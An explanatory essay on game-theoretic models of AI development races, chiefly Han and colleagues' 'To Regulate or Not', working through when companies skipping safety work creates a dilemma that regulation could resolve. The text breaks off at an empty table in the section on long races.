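# When AI safety needs regulation: private gain, social welfare and the length of a development race

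## The claim and the race model behind it

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) argues that legally requiring AI developers to do safety work makes society better off only when what benefits a developer differs from what is best for society. Whether the two differ depends largely on how long the race towards the next breakthrough lasts. The paper derives this from a mathematical model of teams competing to build an AI system first. A later paper by Han, Santos and colleagues, *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, likewise says that explicit regulation becomes paramount "only when individual benefits conflict with the overall societal interests".

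Explicit regulation means that a public authority sets binding rules requiring or forbidding particular conduct during development. It differs from liability, where a court makes a company pay after harm has occurred, and from a voluntary commitment, which a company chooses to make.

Suppose two firms are writing software that drives a car. Each can run its full programme of tests, which costs money and takes months, or skip some of them and launch sooner. If only one firm skips tests, it reaches the market first, and where buyers settle on a single supplier, it wins nearly the whole market. If both skip tests, neither gets ahead of the other, just as if both had tested fully. Both finish sooner, but both risk an undetected defect ruining the business.

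A rule that compels testing is worth having when ruinous defects are neither very rare nor very common, and each firm expects to gain by skipping tests although both would do better if both tested. If such defects are very rare, the rule delays a useful product and prevents few accidents. If they are very common, each firm will test anyway, since an accident would wipe out its own gains.

### Private interest and social interest

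The underlying idea dates from the early twentieth century, when the British economist Arthur Pigou distinguished an investment's private net product, what the investor gains, from its social net product, what everybody gains. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he argued that industrialists care only about the private product, so self-interest directs resources to the socially best use only where the two products coincide. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, gave the standard example, a factory whose smoke harms the neighbours, and observed that economists had largely followed Pigou in analysing it.

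The two products differ because of what is usually called an externality. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, a review of the psychology of cooperation, quotes Buchanan's definition of an externality as present whenever one person's behaviour affects the situation of others without their explicit agreement. Externalities can be good or bad, and Dawes illustrates the bad kind with Garrett Hardin's herdsmen, who share a pasture. Ten bulls on the pasture weigh 1,000 pounds each. When one herdsman adds an eleventh, there is less grass for each bull, and each now weighs 900 pounds. That herdsman now owns two bulls weighing 1,800 pounds in total instead of one weighing 1,000, but the total weight of the herd has fallen from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

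Hardin's pasture is also a social dilemma, which Dawes defines by two properties. Each individual earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone earns less if all defect than if all cooperate. Dawes prefers this definition to one that weighs externalities because it requires comparing only each individual's own payoffs, not one person's gains against another's losses.

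Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts define social welfare in their model as the average payoff of the developers. All developers face the same costs and rewards, so if the average is higher in an industry of safe teams than in an industry of unsafe ones, every team is better off in the safe industry. This measure leaves out people outside the race.

### The premises

The argument for conditional regulation has four steps.

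1. Safety work costs money and speed. A team that does it pays for it in every round and advances more slowly than a team that skips it.
2. Competition spreads whatever conduct pays. Developers copy successful rivals, whether or not the copying leaves the industry better off.
3. It is possible to compare welfare in an industry where everyone develops safely with welfare in an industry where nobody does.
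4. A rule raises welfare only where competition spreads one kind of conduct while welfare is higher under the other.

The last step, the policy conclusion, follows almost directly from the earlier ones. Where competition already produces the better conduct, a rule requiring that conduct changes nothing and costs money to run, while a rule requiring the opposite does harm. The reasoning leaves open whether safe or unsafe development is better. In short races, whenever private gain and social welfare conflict, competition favours unsafe development to everyone's loss, but in long races competition can also favour safe development when unsafe development would be better for society.

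A conflict between private and social interest is necessary for a rule to help, but it is not sufficient, because enforcing the rule may use up more than it gains. Dawes points out that a society which polices its members must support the police out of the gains from cooperation, and that this sometimes takes more than those gains. His example is a collective farm that feeds an agent to stop a worker from selling produce privately, when the agent could have been farming.

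### The rules of the race

The model is a game between two teams, played in rounds. In each round, a team chooses either safe development, where it does the safety work and pays for it, or unsafe development, where it skips that work to save the cost and move faster. The race ends when a team reaches "domain supremacy", a decisive lead in some application of AI. After each round, there is some probability that another round is needed. This probability determines the race length, W, which is the average number of rounds a safe team needs. If the probability is 99%, W is 100 rounds.

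An unsafe team moves s times as fast as a safe one, so it finishes in W/s rounds, where W is the number of rounds a safe team needs. If s is 1.5, a race that takes a safe team 100 rounds takes an unsafe team about 67.

In every round, the market for intermediate AI products also pays a fixed sum, the interim benefit b, which the teams divide in proportion to their speed. Safe teams then subtract the safety cost, c. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, values used in many of the paper's calculations, and assuming for now that nobody ever catches an unsafe team, one round pays as follows.

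| A team's conduct | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Two safe teams split the market of 4 evenly and pay 1 each for safety, which leaves each with 1. When a safe team meets an unsafe one, they split the market in the ratio 1 to 1.5. The unsafe team gets 2.4 and pays nothing, while the safe team gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after paying 1. Two unsafe teams get 2 each.

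These payoffs alone do not create a social dilemma. A team earns more by skipping safety work whether its rival is safe or unsafe, which satisfies the first of Dawes's two properties. The second is not satisfied, because two unsafe teams earn twice as much as two safe ones. Within a single round, safety work only lowers a team's payoff, so any reason to do it has to come from the risk of disaster.

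The model represents that risk as the setback probability, p_r, the chance that a team which is unsafe throughout loses all its gains, both interim income and the prize, in a disaster. According to *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a sequel on rewards and sanctions, the probability of a setback rises with the number of rounds in which the winning team omitted its precautions. Each team bears only its own loss, so a safe rival keeps what it has earned.

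An earlier race model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), treated disaster differently. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each competitor in that model picks a level of safety once, the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its own safety level, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

Private and social interest diverge in the newer model because the teams are competing, not because of accident damage, since a setback strikes only the team that took the risk. Part of what an unsafe team gains over a safe rival is market share and prize money that the rival would otherwise have had, and the unsafe team has no reason to count the rival's loss. This is an externality by Buchanan's definition, but an unusual one for an argument about AI safety, because the people a safety rule protects are the competing developers.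 Injury to bystanders would be a second externality, which the basic model leaves out. In one variant, the safe rival also loses some or all of its payoff in a disaster. The paper describes its main results as robust to this change, but the variant still counts only losses inside the race.

In each round, an unsafe team may also be found out, with detection probability p_fo. Customers then do not use its product, so it earns nothing that round and an undetected rival collects the whole interim benefit. At a detection probability of one half, an unsafe team facing a safe one earns an average of 1.2 per round instead of 2.4, while the safe team earns 1.8 instead of 0.6. Two unsafe teams earn 1.5 each instead of 2. Detection resembles a loss of customers more than a legal ban, because the team keeps its speed and can still win the prize.

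The prize, B, goes to the first team to finish, and teams that finish together share it. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments* presents the analysis as applicable to other technology races, especially winner-takes-all races. A later review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), objects that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races although advanced AI may support several coexisting products, and that they neglect the social setting of development, such as users' expectations. If second place is still profitable, or if buyers pay extra for a careful supplier, a slow team loses less than the model implies and has less reason to skip safety work.

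In the model, a team follows one of three strategies over the whole race. It can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means it starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival, and noted that earlier race models often omit it. The omission matters because, in their calculations, this strategy was the most successful at intermediate levels of private risk.

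### From one round to a whole race

The model compares strategies by their average earnings per round over a full race. Two safe teams finish together after W rounds and share the prize, so each receives B/2W per round on top of its interim income. An unsafe team that faces a safe one wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, which *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives as sB/W per round. Two unsafe teams also finish early but split the prize, so each receives sB/2W per round. To account for the setback, the model then multiplies everything an always unsafe team earns by (1 − p_r).

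The authors' calculations typically use a prize of 10,000 and a race length of 100 rounds for a short race or a million for a long one. In the short race, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the interim market income of 4. In the long race, it is worth 0.01 per round and hardly matters. "Short" and "long" therefore describe the size of the prize per round relative to that income, not a number of years. The original paper calls the two cases "early" and "late". The averages below still assume that detection is zero.

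| Strategy, and the rival it meets | Short race (W = 100) | Long race (W = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe, against always safe | 51 | 1.005 |
| Always safe, against always unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe, against always safe | 152.4 × (1 − p_r) | 2.415 × (1 − p_r) |
| Always unsafe, against always unsafe | 77 × (1 − p_r) | 2.008 × (1 − p_r) |
| Always unsafe, against conditionally safe | 152.0 × (1 − p_r) | 2.015 × (1 − p_r) |
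| Conditionally safe, against always unsafe | 1.98 | 2.000 |

A conditionally safe team never has reason to retaliate against an always safe team or another conditionally safe team, so it earns the same as an always safe team would in its place.

The last two rows show how severe the winner-take-all rule is. A conditionally safe team falls half a step behind in the opening round, when it is careful and its rival is not. It then matches the rival's speed for the remaining rounds, about 66 of them, but the rival still takes the whole prize. The conditionally safe team skips safety work in every round but the first, yet its payoff includes no setback factor. This fits the rule that the risk depends on what the winner omitted, but it is lenient toward the loser. It also helps make conditional safety attractive in long races, where losing the prize barely reduces a team's payoff.

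Averaging per round also has a large effect on the welfare comparison. An all-unsafe industry receives the same prize as an all-safe one, but sooner, so the prize contributes 75 per round to each unsafe team and 50 to each safe one. Averaging per round makes sense if a new race follows each finished one, because a faster industry then wins more prizes in a decade. If the prize comes only once, the total per race is arguably the better measure. In the short race, each safe team ends with a total of 5,100, and each unsafe team with about 5,133 if it escapes disaster. By that measure, even some setback probabilities below 1% would be enough to make the all-safe industry better. Much of the case for risk-taking in the model's short races therefore depends on counting speed as a benefit. People who doubt that society gains in proportion when AI arrives earlier have reason to question the third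 premise.

### How conduct spreads

The second premise, that competition spreads whatever conduct benefits a team, needs a mechanism. In the race model, that mechanism comes from evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists developed to study how behaviour spreads in animal populations. Teams look at how others are doing and copy successful conduct more often than unsuccessful conduct, so they don't have to calculate or plan ahead.

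In this model, a population of teams, typically 100, race in pairs, and a team's success is its average payoff across its races. From time to time, one team compares itself with another and may adopt the other's strategy. It does so with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other team's lead in payoff and β, the intensity of selection, measures how closely teams pay attention to success. When β is zero, the team copies the other half the time, whatever the lead. When β is 0.1, it copies a team with a 10-point lead 73% of the time. When β is 1, it copies a team with a 5-point lead more than 99% of the time. A low β allows for error, habit and poor information, all of which real companies have.

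New strategies appear so rarely that when one team in a uniform population tries one, it either spreads to every team or dies out before the next appears. If payoffs made no difference, a new strategy tried by one team among 100 would have a 1% chance of spreading to all of them. Better payoffs raise that chance and worse ones lower it. These chances determine the share of time the population spends, in the long run, in the always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe state. The authors are referring to this share when they report that a strategy dominates.

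Risk dominance is a simpler test that gives nearly the same information. One strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more, on average, against an even mix of the two. ("Risk" here means uncertainty about which strategy the rival will follow, not the risk of accidents.) In a large population, if unsafe development is risk-dominant, a single unsafe team is more likely to convert a safe industry than a single safe team is to convert an unsafe one.

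The short race in the table shows how the test and the welfare comparison work together. When the setback probability is 0.5, a safe team averages about 26 per round against an even mix of safe and unsafe teams, while an unsafe team averages about 57, so competition favours unsafe development. Yet each team earns 51 if all are safe and only 38.5 if all are unsafe. Private and social interest therefore conflict, and a rule that enforces safety work could make every team better off. The conflict disappears at a setback probability of 0.1, where unsafe development does better on both measures, and at 0.9, where safe development does. The exact boundaries between these cases depend on the speed advantage in short races, and on detection, market income and the cost of safety in long ones.

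At a setback probability of one half, the race is also a social dilemma in Dawes's strict sense, since the unsafe team does better against both a safe rival (76 to 51) and an unsafe one (38.5 to 0.6). The authors use the word "dilemma" more broadly. At a setback probability of 0.7, a team that expects its rival to be safe does better by being safe itself, earning 51 rather than about 46. Unsafe development is still risk-dominant, because a safe team that has misjudged its rival earns next to nothing. Every team in this range would develop safely if it could trust the others to do the same, which suggests that a remedy weaker than a legal prohibition might be enough. At one half, such trust would not help, because a team does better by being unsafe even when it is certain its rival will be safe.

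### Why a model, and why an idealised one

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts announced the project in 2019 with a research agenda on what they called the AI bidding war. With Santos as a co-author, they released the model as a preprint the same year and published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, helped fund the work. Members of the group later extended the model to cover rewards and fines, races among unequal competitors, and voluntary safety agreements.

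Han and colleagues say they built a model because data on the race are hard to get. Companies do not publish how much safety work they skip, and nobody has accident statistics for a technology still in development. Han and colleagues add that even a regulator who knew how long a race would last would need estimates of the risk and of the gain from taking it, and that such data are usually missing when they would be most useful.

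The journal version goes further and speaks of an "alleged" race. It cites the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that a situation people believe to be real has real consequences. Developers who believe that rivals are cutting corners may cut corners themselves, whether or not the rivals ever did. The title calls the race "idealised", which is fair because real developers differ in size, change their minds and sell to customers with opinions of their own, and real safety work comes in degrees.

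A model of this kind can show that the conclusion follows from the premises and which quantities it depends on, but it cannot show that AI companies behave as its teams do. Knowing those quantities is useful because people arguing for or against AI regulation often take for granted that safety and private interest always conflict, or that they never do. In the game, with the same two strategies, whether they conflict depends on a few numbers.

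The group was less precise in its article for a wider public, *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, published in The Conversation. The article divides races into "AI sprints", which it would make sense to regulate, and "AI marathons", which need regulation less urgently. This distinction leaves out the setback probability. In the model, a sprint doesn't need regulation if skipping tests almost never leads to disaster, or if skipping them is so dangerous that no team would do it.

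## Short races: when competition favours unsafe development

In a short race, a team's earnings depend almost entirely on whether it wins. When two safe teams compete, each averages 51 per round, and 50 of that comes from the prize. Counting only the prize leaves four payoffs, and both thresholds follow from them in a few lines of algebra.

### The two thresholds

The algebra is simplest in units of B/2W, the amount a safe team earns per round when it shares the prize with a safe rival.

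| A team's conduct | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

The 2 arises because an unsafe team that beats a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, and the s because it does so in fewer rounds.

The collective threshold comes from comparing an industry where everyone is safe with one where nobody is. The safe industry does better if

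1 > s(1 − p_r), which means 1 − p_r < 1/s, or **p_r > 1 − 1/s**.

An unsafe industry wins prizes s times as often as a safe one but keeps only a fraction 1 − p_r of them. If s is 1.5, the extra speed is worthwhile unless the industry loses more than a third of its prizes, so the threshold for p_r is about 0.33.

The selection threshold comes from the test of risk dominance, in which each kind of team faces an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe team earns 1 from one kind of rival and 0 from the other. An unsafe team earns 2s(1 − p_r) and s(1 − p_r), which add up to 3s(1 − p_r). Competition therefore favours safe development if

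1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or **p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)**.

When s is 1.5, this threshold is 0.78. *To Regulate or Not* gives the same two conditions, and its calculations for a population of 100 teams agree with them. At a setback probability of 0.6, nearly all teams end up unsafe, while at 0.9 safe and conditionally safe teams dominate.

Adding the interim income and the safety cost back in changes very little. With the values used so far and no detection, the thresholds move to 0.34 and 0.775. Even if customers caught every unsafe team in every round, the selection threshold would fall only to 0.76, because a team that is caught can still win the prize.

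Conditional safety makes no difference either, because a team that copies an unsafe rival from the second round onwards still loses the prize. The thresholds also hold if a disaster ruins the safe rival as well as the unsafe winner, because a safe team that has lost a short race has almost nothing left to lose.

### What a safety mandate does to welfare

The thresholds divide short races into three zones. Suppose a public authority requires every team to do the safety work, every team obeys, and enforcement costs nothing. With s at 1.5 and the interim income included, the average payoff per round then changes as follows.

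| Setback probability | Zone | Without the mandate | With the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Innovation | 69.3 | 51 |
| 0.5 | Dilemma | 38.5 | 51 |
| 0.7 | Dilemma | 23.1 | 51 |
| 0.9 | Compliance | 51 | 51 |

In the innovation zone, below 0.33, the mandate costs developers up to a third of their earnings because it slows them down to prevent disasters that rarely happen. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, competition has already made the industry safe, so the mandate adds only its own running costs. *To Regulate or Not* allows one exception. If teams are still experimenting and take little notice of who succeeds, it can help to encourage safety in the compliance zone and risk-taking in the innovation zone.

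Within the dilemma zone, the benefit of the mandate grows with the risk, starting from zero at the collective threshold. Just below the selection threshold, an unsafe industry earns a third of what a safe one would, whatever the speed advantage, so the mandate triples everyone's earnings. Just above that threshold, the mandate achieves nothing because the risk is high enough to make it unnecessary.

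Counting harm to people outside the race would lower the level of risk at which safe development becomes better for society, and so shrink the innovation zone.

A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds. The dilemma zone runs from 0.50 to 0.83 if unsafe development is twice as fast, and from 0.67 to 0.89 if it is three times as fast. The collective threshold rises because welfare is measured by earnings per round, so winning prizes faster increases it. If welfare and the success that teams imitate were both measured by earnings per race instead, s would drop out of the formulas. The dilemma zone would run from almost zero to 0.67, and the innovation zone would practically disappear.

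### Two problems inside the dilemma zone

Han and colleagues treat the dilemma zone as a single range, although trust between firms could solve the problem at a setback probability of 0.7 but not at 0.5. Their payoffs imply an exact boundary between the two cases, though they do not report it.

A firm that is certain its rival will be safe expects to earn 1 if it is safe too and 2s(1 − p_r) if it cuts corners. Cutting corners is more profitable if p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 when s is 1.5. If the firm is certain its rival will be unsafe, cutting corners is always more profitable, because the firm would earn nothing by being safe.

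Between 0.33 and 0.67, the race is therefore a social dilemma in Dawes's strict sense, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma when there are two players.

Between 0.67 and 0.78, a firm does best by matching its rival. An industry in which every firm develops safely is stable, because no firm gains by switching alone, but so is one in which every firm develops unsafely. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the others not to chase a hare. The prisoner's dilemma covers three quarters of the dilemma zone and the assurance problem one quarter, whatever the speed advantage.

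The payoffs also determine how sure a firm must be that its rival will be safe before it should be safe itself. At a setback probability of 0.7, it must be at least 82% sure. This falls to 60% at a probability of 0.75 and to 50% at the selection threshold. Even in the compliance zone, a firm that is certain its rival will be unsafe gains nothing by being safe, but an industry there moves to safe development more easily than it moves away from it.

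The two ranges need different rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule has to change the payoff from unsafe development and stay in force, because firms will be tempted again as soon as it lapses. The rule also has to apply to the prize for winning the race, since the weak effect of detection shows that taking away a firm's sales during the race is not enough.

Suppose a regulator denies an unsafe winner the prize with some fixed probability. At the bottom of the dilemma zone, where the temptation is greatest, that probability must exceed one half to keep an all-safe industry safe, and two thirds for competition to favour safety in a mixed industry. Both thresholds hold for any speed advantage. At a setback probability of 0.5, with s at 1.5, they fall to one third and 56%.

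In the assurance range, an authority may only need to inspect every firm and publish its findings, so that each firm can see that the others are doing the safety work. A temporary mandate could also succeed, since no firm would want to skip this work after the mandate ended. Either remedy must cover every serious competitor to work.

In practice, firms also have to agree roughly about the risk. If one firm puts the setback probability at 0.72 and another at 0.60, the second faces a prisoner's dilemma even though the first does not. The second will cut corners even if it fully trusts its rival to be safe. Once the first firm suspects this, it loses its own reason to be safe. A lighter rule therefore depends on the most optimistic firm being cautious enough.

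### More teams

So far, the race has had only two teams. With N teams, a safe team gets 1/N of the prize if all its rivals are also safe, and nothing otherwise. Unsafe teams split the prize equally among themselves, so an unsafe team takes all of it if it is the only one, half if there are two, and 1/N if every team is unsafe.

The test of risk dominance for N teams gives equal weight to every possible number of unsafe rivals, from none to all. Over these cases, the safe team's shares add up to 1/N. The unsafe team's shares add up to 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, a sum usually written H_N, which is then multiplied by s(1 − p_r) for speed and risk. Safe development wins the comparison if

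**p_r > 1 − 1/(N · H_N · s)**.

For two teams, H_N is 1.5 and the formula gives the earlier threshold of 1 − 1/(3s). For five teams, H_N is about 2.28, and with s at 1.5 the selection threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94. The boundary between the two problems inside the dilemma zone also rises, to 1 − 1/(Ns), because a team that cuts corners in a safe industry takes N times its previous share. The boundaries for the same value of s are as follows.

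| Number of teams | Collective threshold | Boundary between prisoner's dilemma and assurance | Selection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Adding teams does not change the collective threshold, because safe and unsafe industries both divide the prize by N. It widens the dilemma zone by raising the upper limit. With five teams, competition produces safe development only when an unsafe team is almost sure to ruin itself, and the range in which trust alone would be enough shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.07. A crowded race therefore needs regulation over a wider range of risk, and that regulation needs to be of the stricter kind.

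More competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a supply chain in which one provider sells access to its model to firms that use it in their own products. These firms bear some of the costs of an unsafe model, so they will pay more for a safe one, and competition among them generally raises the provider's investment in safety. However, these competitors are the provider's customers, and nobody is racing for a prize. Among developers, the evidence from models mostly points the other way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

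### What the teams know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older race model in which extra teams also increase the danger, with one exception that depends on information. Chance sets each team's skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

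A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between teams, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Han and colleagues' short races resemble that extreme, because a team that loses earns about as little as one ruined by a setback.

Suppose no team knows anybody's skill, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth the team's safety level times e. But lowering safety also slightly raises the chance of disaster if the team wins, which each of n teams does with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en. Each additional team makes every team less likely to win, which reduces the expected loss from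 lowering safety but leaves the gain unchanged.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. At an enmity of 0.5, the three formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
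| Only its own skill | 19% | 44% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

The middle row is the exception. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1%. Only unskilled teams cut corners in this case, and with five teams, an unskilled one is unlikely to win. When all skills are public, the leading team takes fewer precautions the closer the runner-up is, and adding teams usually narrows that gap.

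Armstrong and colleagues also point out that teams are always safest when they know nobody's skill, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own skill or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on μ. When both are low, knowing everyone's skill can be safer.

Newer work gives a reason against secrecy, which the previous point seems to favour. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. AI companies do hide their capabilities, at least for a while. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this in a race by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a delay.

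The two findings are compatible because firms can use information differently in each setting. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team chooses its safety level once, so it can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use information to check that a rival is holding back, and respond if it isn't. In the assurance problem, a firm needs to know whether its rivals are doing their safety work, which an inspector could report without revealing how capable their systems are. If only capabilities were published, a leader might learn only that a rival is close behind.

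### Speed from other sources

*Racing to the Precipice* can also be used to test one of the assumptions behind the thresholds. In Han and colleagues' game, all safe teams move at the same speed, so a team can get ahead only by cutting safety. Real developers also differ in computing power, data, talent and luck. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the probability of disaster always falls as skill becomes more important. When skill counts for almost nothing, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions, so equal teams are close to the worst case.

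Suppose instead that one firm in the short race is 1.6 times as fast as its rival when both are equally careful, and that cutting safety still multiplies a firm's speed by 1.5. The slower firm cannot win even if it abandons all its precautions. The faster firm will finish first whether or not it cuts safety, so it only has to decide whether getting the prize sooner is worth the risk of losing it. It does better by being safe if that risk, p_r, is above 1 − 1/s. This is also the collective threshold, so the dilemma zone disappears without any rule.

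If the leader is only 1.2 times as fast, the dilemma returns. The slower firm can overtake a careful leader by skipping precautions, and the leader can stay ahead by skipping them too. A short race is dangerous when the lead is so small that skipping precautions could reverse it. A regulator would have less reason to worry about an industry with one firm far ahead than about one with several firms close together, as long as the harm from a disaster falls on the firm that caused it.

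Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to make a race safer without forbidding anything. Funders could favour technical approaches where cutting safety adds little speed. Teams could share technology, agree on common aims or merge. Merging reduces the number of competitors and removes the enmity between the teams that join, but they note that secrecy about capabilities can make it hard to build the necessary trust.

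### Whether the fastest team takes everything

The other assumption, that any speed advantage wins the whole prize, accounts for much more of the result. It produces a strange jump at low speeds. If cutting safety brings no extra speed, teams finish together, unsafe development in a short race saves only the small safety cost, and there is practically no dilemma. If cutting safety makes a team 1% faster, that team wins everything, and the dilemma zone stretches from 0.01 to 0.67. In a real market, a product released a day before its rival rarely takes every customer.

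Suppose instead that teams divide the prize in proportion to their speed, as they already divide the interim income. When s is 1.5, an unsafe team takes 60% and its safe rival 40%. If both collect when the faster team finishes, the selection threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.33, which equals the collective threshold, so the dilemma zone disappears. If the safe team has to finish its own race before it collects, the selection threshold falls only to 0.45 and a narrow dilemma zone remains. If the split is 75% to 25% and both are paid when the faster team finishes, the selection threshold is 0.53. These results come from extending the model and are not in the paper, but they show that the case for a mandate in short races depends heavily on the loser getting nothing.

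Even if the prize is split 60–40 and collected at the earlier moment, a single firm in an otherwise safe industry could still gain by cutting corners at any setback probability up to 0.44. But its rivals would no longer have to follow. At a setback probability of 0.4, a safe firm earns more from its 40% than it would by becoming unsafe too, so only some firms would tend to remain unsafe.

Evidence from real markets is less extreme than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms which delay a release for further testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. That is a reason to cut corners, but a weaker one than the risk of losing everything. Han and Lenaerts, who helped develop the race model, have themselves come to doubt its winner-takes-all assumption. They co-wrote *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review that criticises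 existing models for concentrating on such races. Its counter-example is the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built, where open models such as Llama and Mistral exist alongside commercial services, with different specialities and prices. But the review also says that AI development often has "winner-takes-most dynamics", which would put it somewhere between an even split and the original game.

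The winner might also be unable to keep the prize. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, points out that this may happen if several developers reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, or if espionage, independent discovery or the spread of the technology prevents a monopoly. Its argument still depends on the possibility that the first developer to reach advanced AI gains a decisive advantage, and it maintains that making the race cheaper to enter does not reduce that prize.

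Researchers still build this assumption into new race games. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies race for an average of nine rounds, and the company ahead at the end takes the whole prize of 100, however small its lead. The company that finishes behind also faces no risk of a setback, even if it was unsafe in every round. Experiments with such games, including the laboratory experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, can show how players respond to an all-or-nothing prize, but not whether AI companies are competing for one.

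### Developers with unequal connections

In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to race against and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues, replaces this with networks in which developers race against and copy only their neighbours. The simulations had populations of up to about a thousand developers, each either always safe or always unsafe.

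On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results hardly differed from the original ones, and adding the four diagonal neighbours changed little. But on scale-free networks, where most developers have few connections and a handful of hubs have very many, safe development survived at much lower setback probabilities. The dilemma zone of the short race shrank but did not vanish, and it shrank most in networks where a developer's neighbours also tended to be connected to each other.

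Cimpeanu and colleagues found that hubs in short races tend to be safer than other developers. A likely reason is that neighbours copy a hub, which then has to compete against its imitators. At a setback probability of 0.5, an unsafe hub does well at first, but once its neighbours have copied it, it averages 38.5 per round in each race, while a safe hub surrounded by safe imitators averages 51. Because a hub takes part in many races, this difference adds up, and safe hubs become the most successful developers.

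They then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In the dilemma zone, safety spread sharply through the rest of the population once these hubs had changed, and converting less connected developers afterwards added little. In the innovation zone, where the same intervention does harm, it reduced risk-taking much more gradually. This suggests that an authority unsure about the risk could do fairly well by binding only the most influential developers, provided it binds enough of them. Giving committed developers extra funding or making them faster did not compensate for having too few of them.

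How far this applies to AI depends on what a connection represents. The benefit appears when a developer's payoff is the sum of its earnings from many separate races. It almost disappears when the payoff is the average, which would be a reasonable measure if every additional market costs money to compete in. The benefit also requires developers to compete mostly with different rivals. A few companies that all compete with one another for the same breakthrough are as equally connected as the teams in the basic model, so the result is more reassuring about the wide market for AI applications than about a race between a handful of leading laboratories.

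## Long races: why the conflict can reverse

In a long race, the prize is spread over so many rounds that almost all of a team's income comes from what it sells along the way. Skipping safety work still saves money, but finishing first brings little. Competition can then make teams more careful than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that case.

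### What makes a race long

*To Regulate or Not* introduces race length as a matter of time. Han and colleagues cite surveys in which AI experts give widely differing dates for when supremacy will be reached. Their formulas, however, depend on the prize per round relative to the interim benefit.

Suppose a round is a month and a safe team needs W = 100 rounds, a little over eight years. If the prize is 10,000 and the market is worth 4 a month, the race is short, because the prize spread over those rounds is worth 100 a month, far more than the market. If the prize is only 10, it is worth 0.1 a month, and the race is long even though it still takes eight years. Counting in half-months doesn't change either result, because W doubles while the market income and safety cost per round halve.

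If sales of existing products grow tenfold while the prize and the finishing date stay the same, the race becomes longer in the model's sense. Forecasting the year advanced AI will arrive is therefore not enough to determine whether developers are in a long or a short race.

### The thresholds without the prize

Without the prize, and with no detection, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − p_r) each. The safe industry does better if

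1 > 2(1 − p_r), or **p_r > 0.50**.

In general, the collective threshold is 2c/b, the safety cost as a share of a team's half of the market. Safety work is collectively worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is greater than the share of income the work consumes. That share is 0.5 in this example, and it would be 0.05 if safety work cost 0.1 per round instead of 1.

The selection threshold depends on which kind of safe team competes with the unsafe ones. Han and colleagues give most weight to conditionally safe teams, which start safe and then copy their rival. The opening round hardly counts in a long race, so the average payoffs are as follows.

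| Strategy | Rival is conditionally safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
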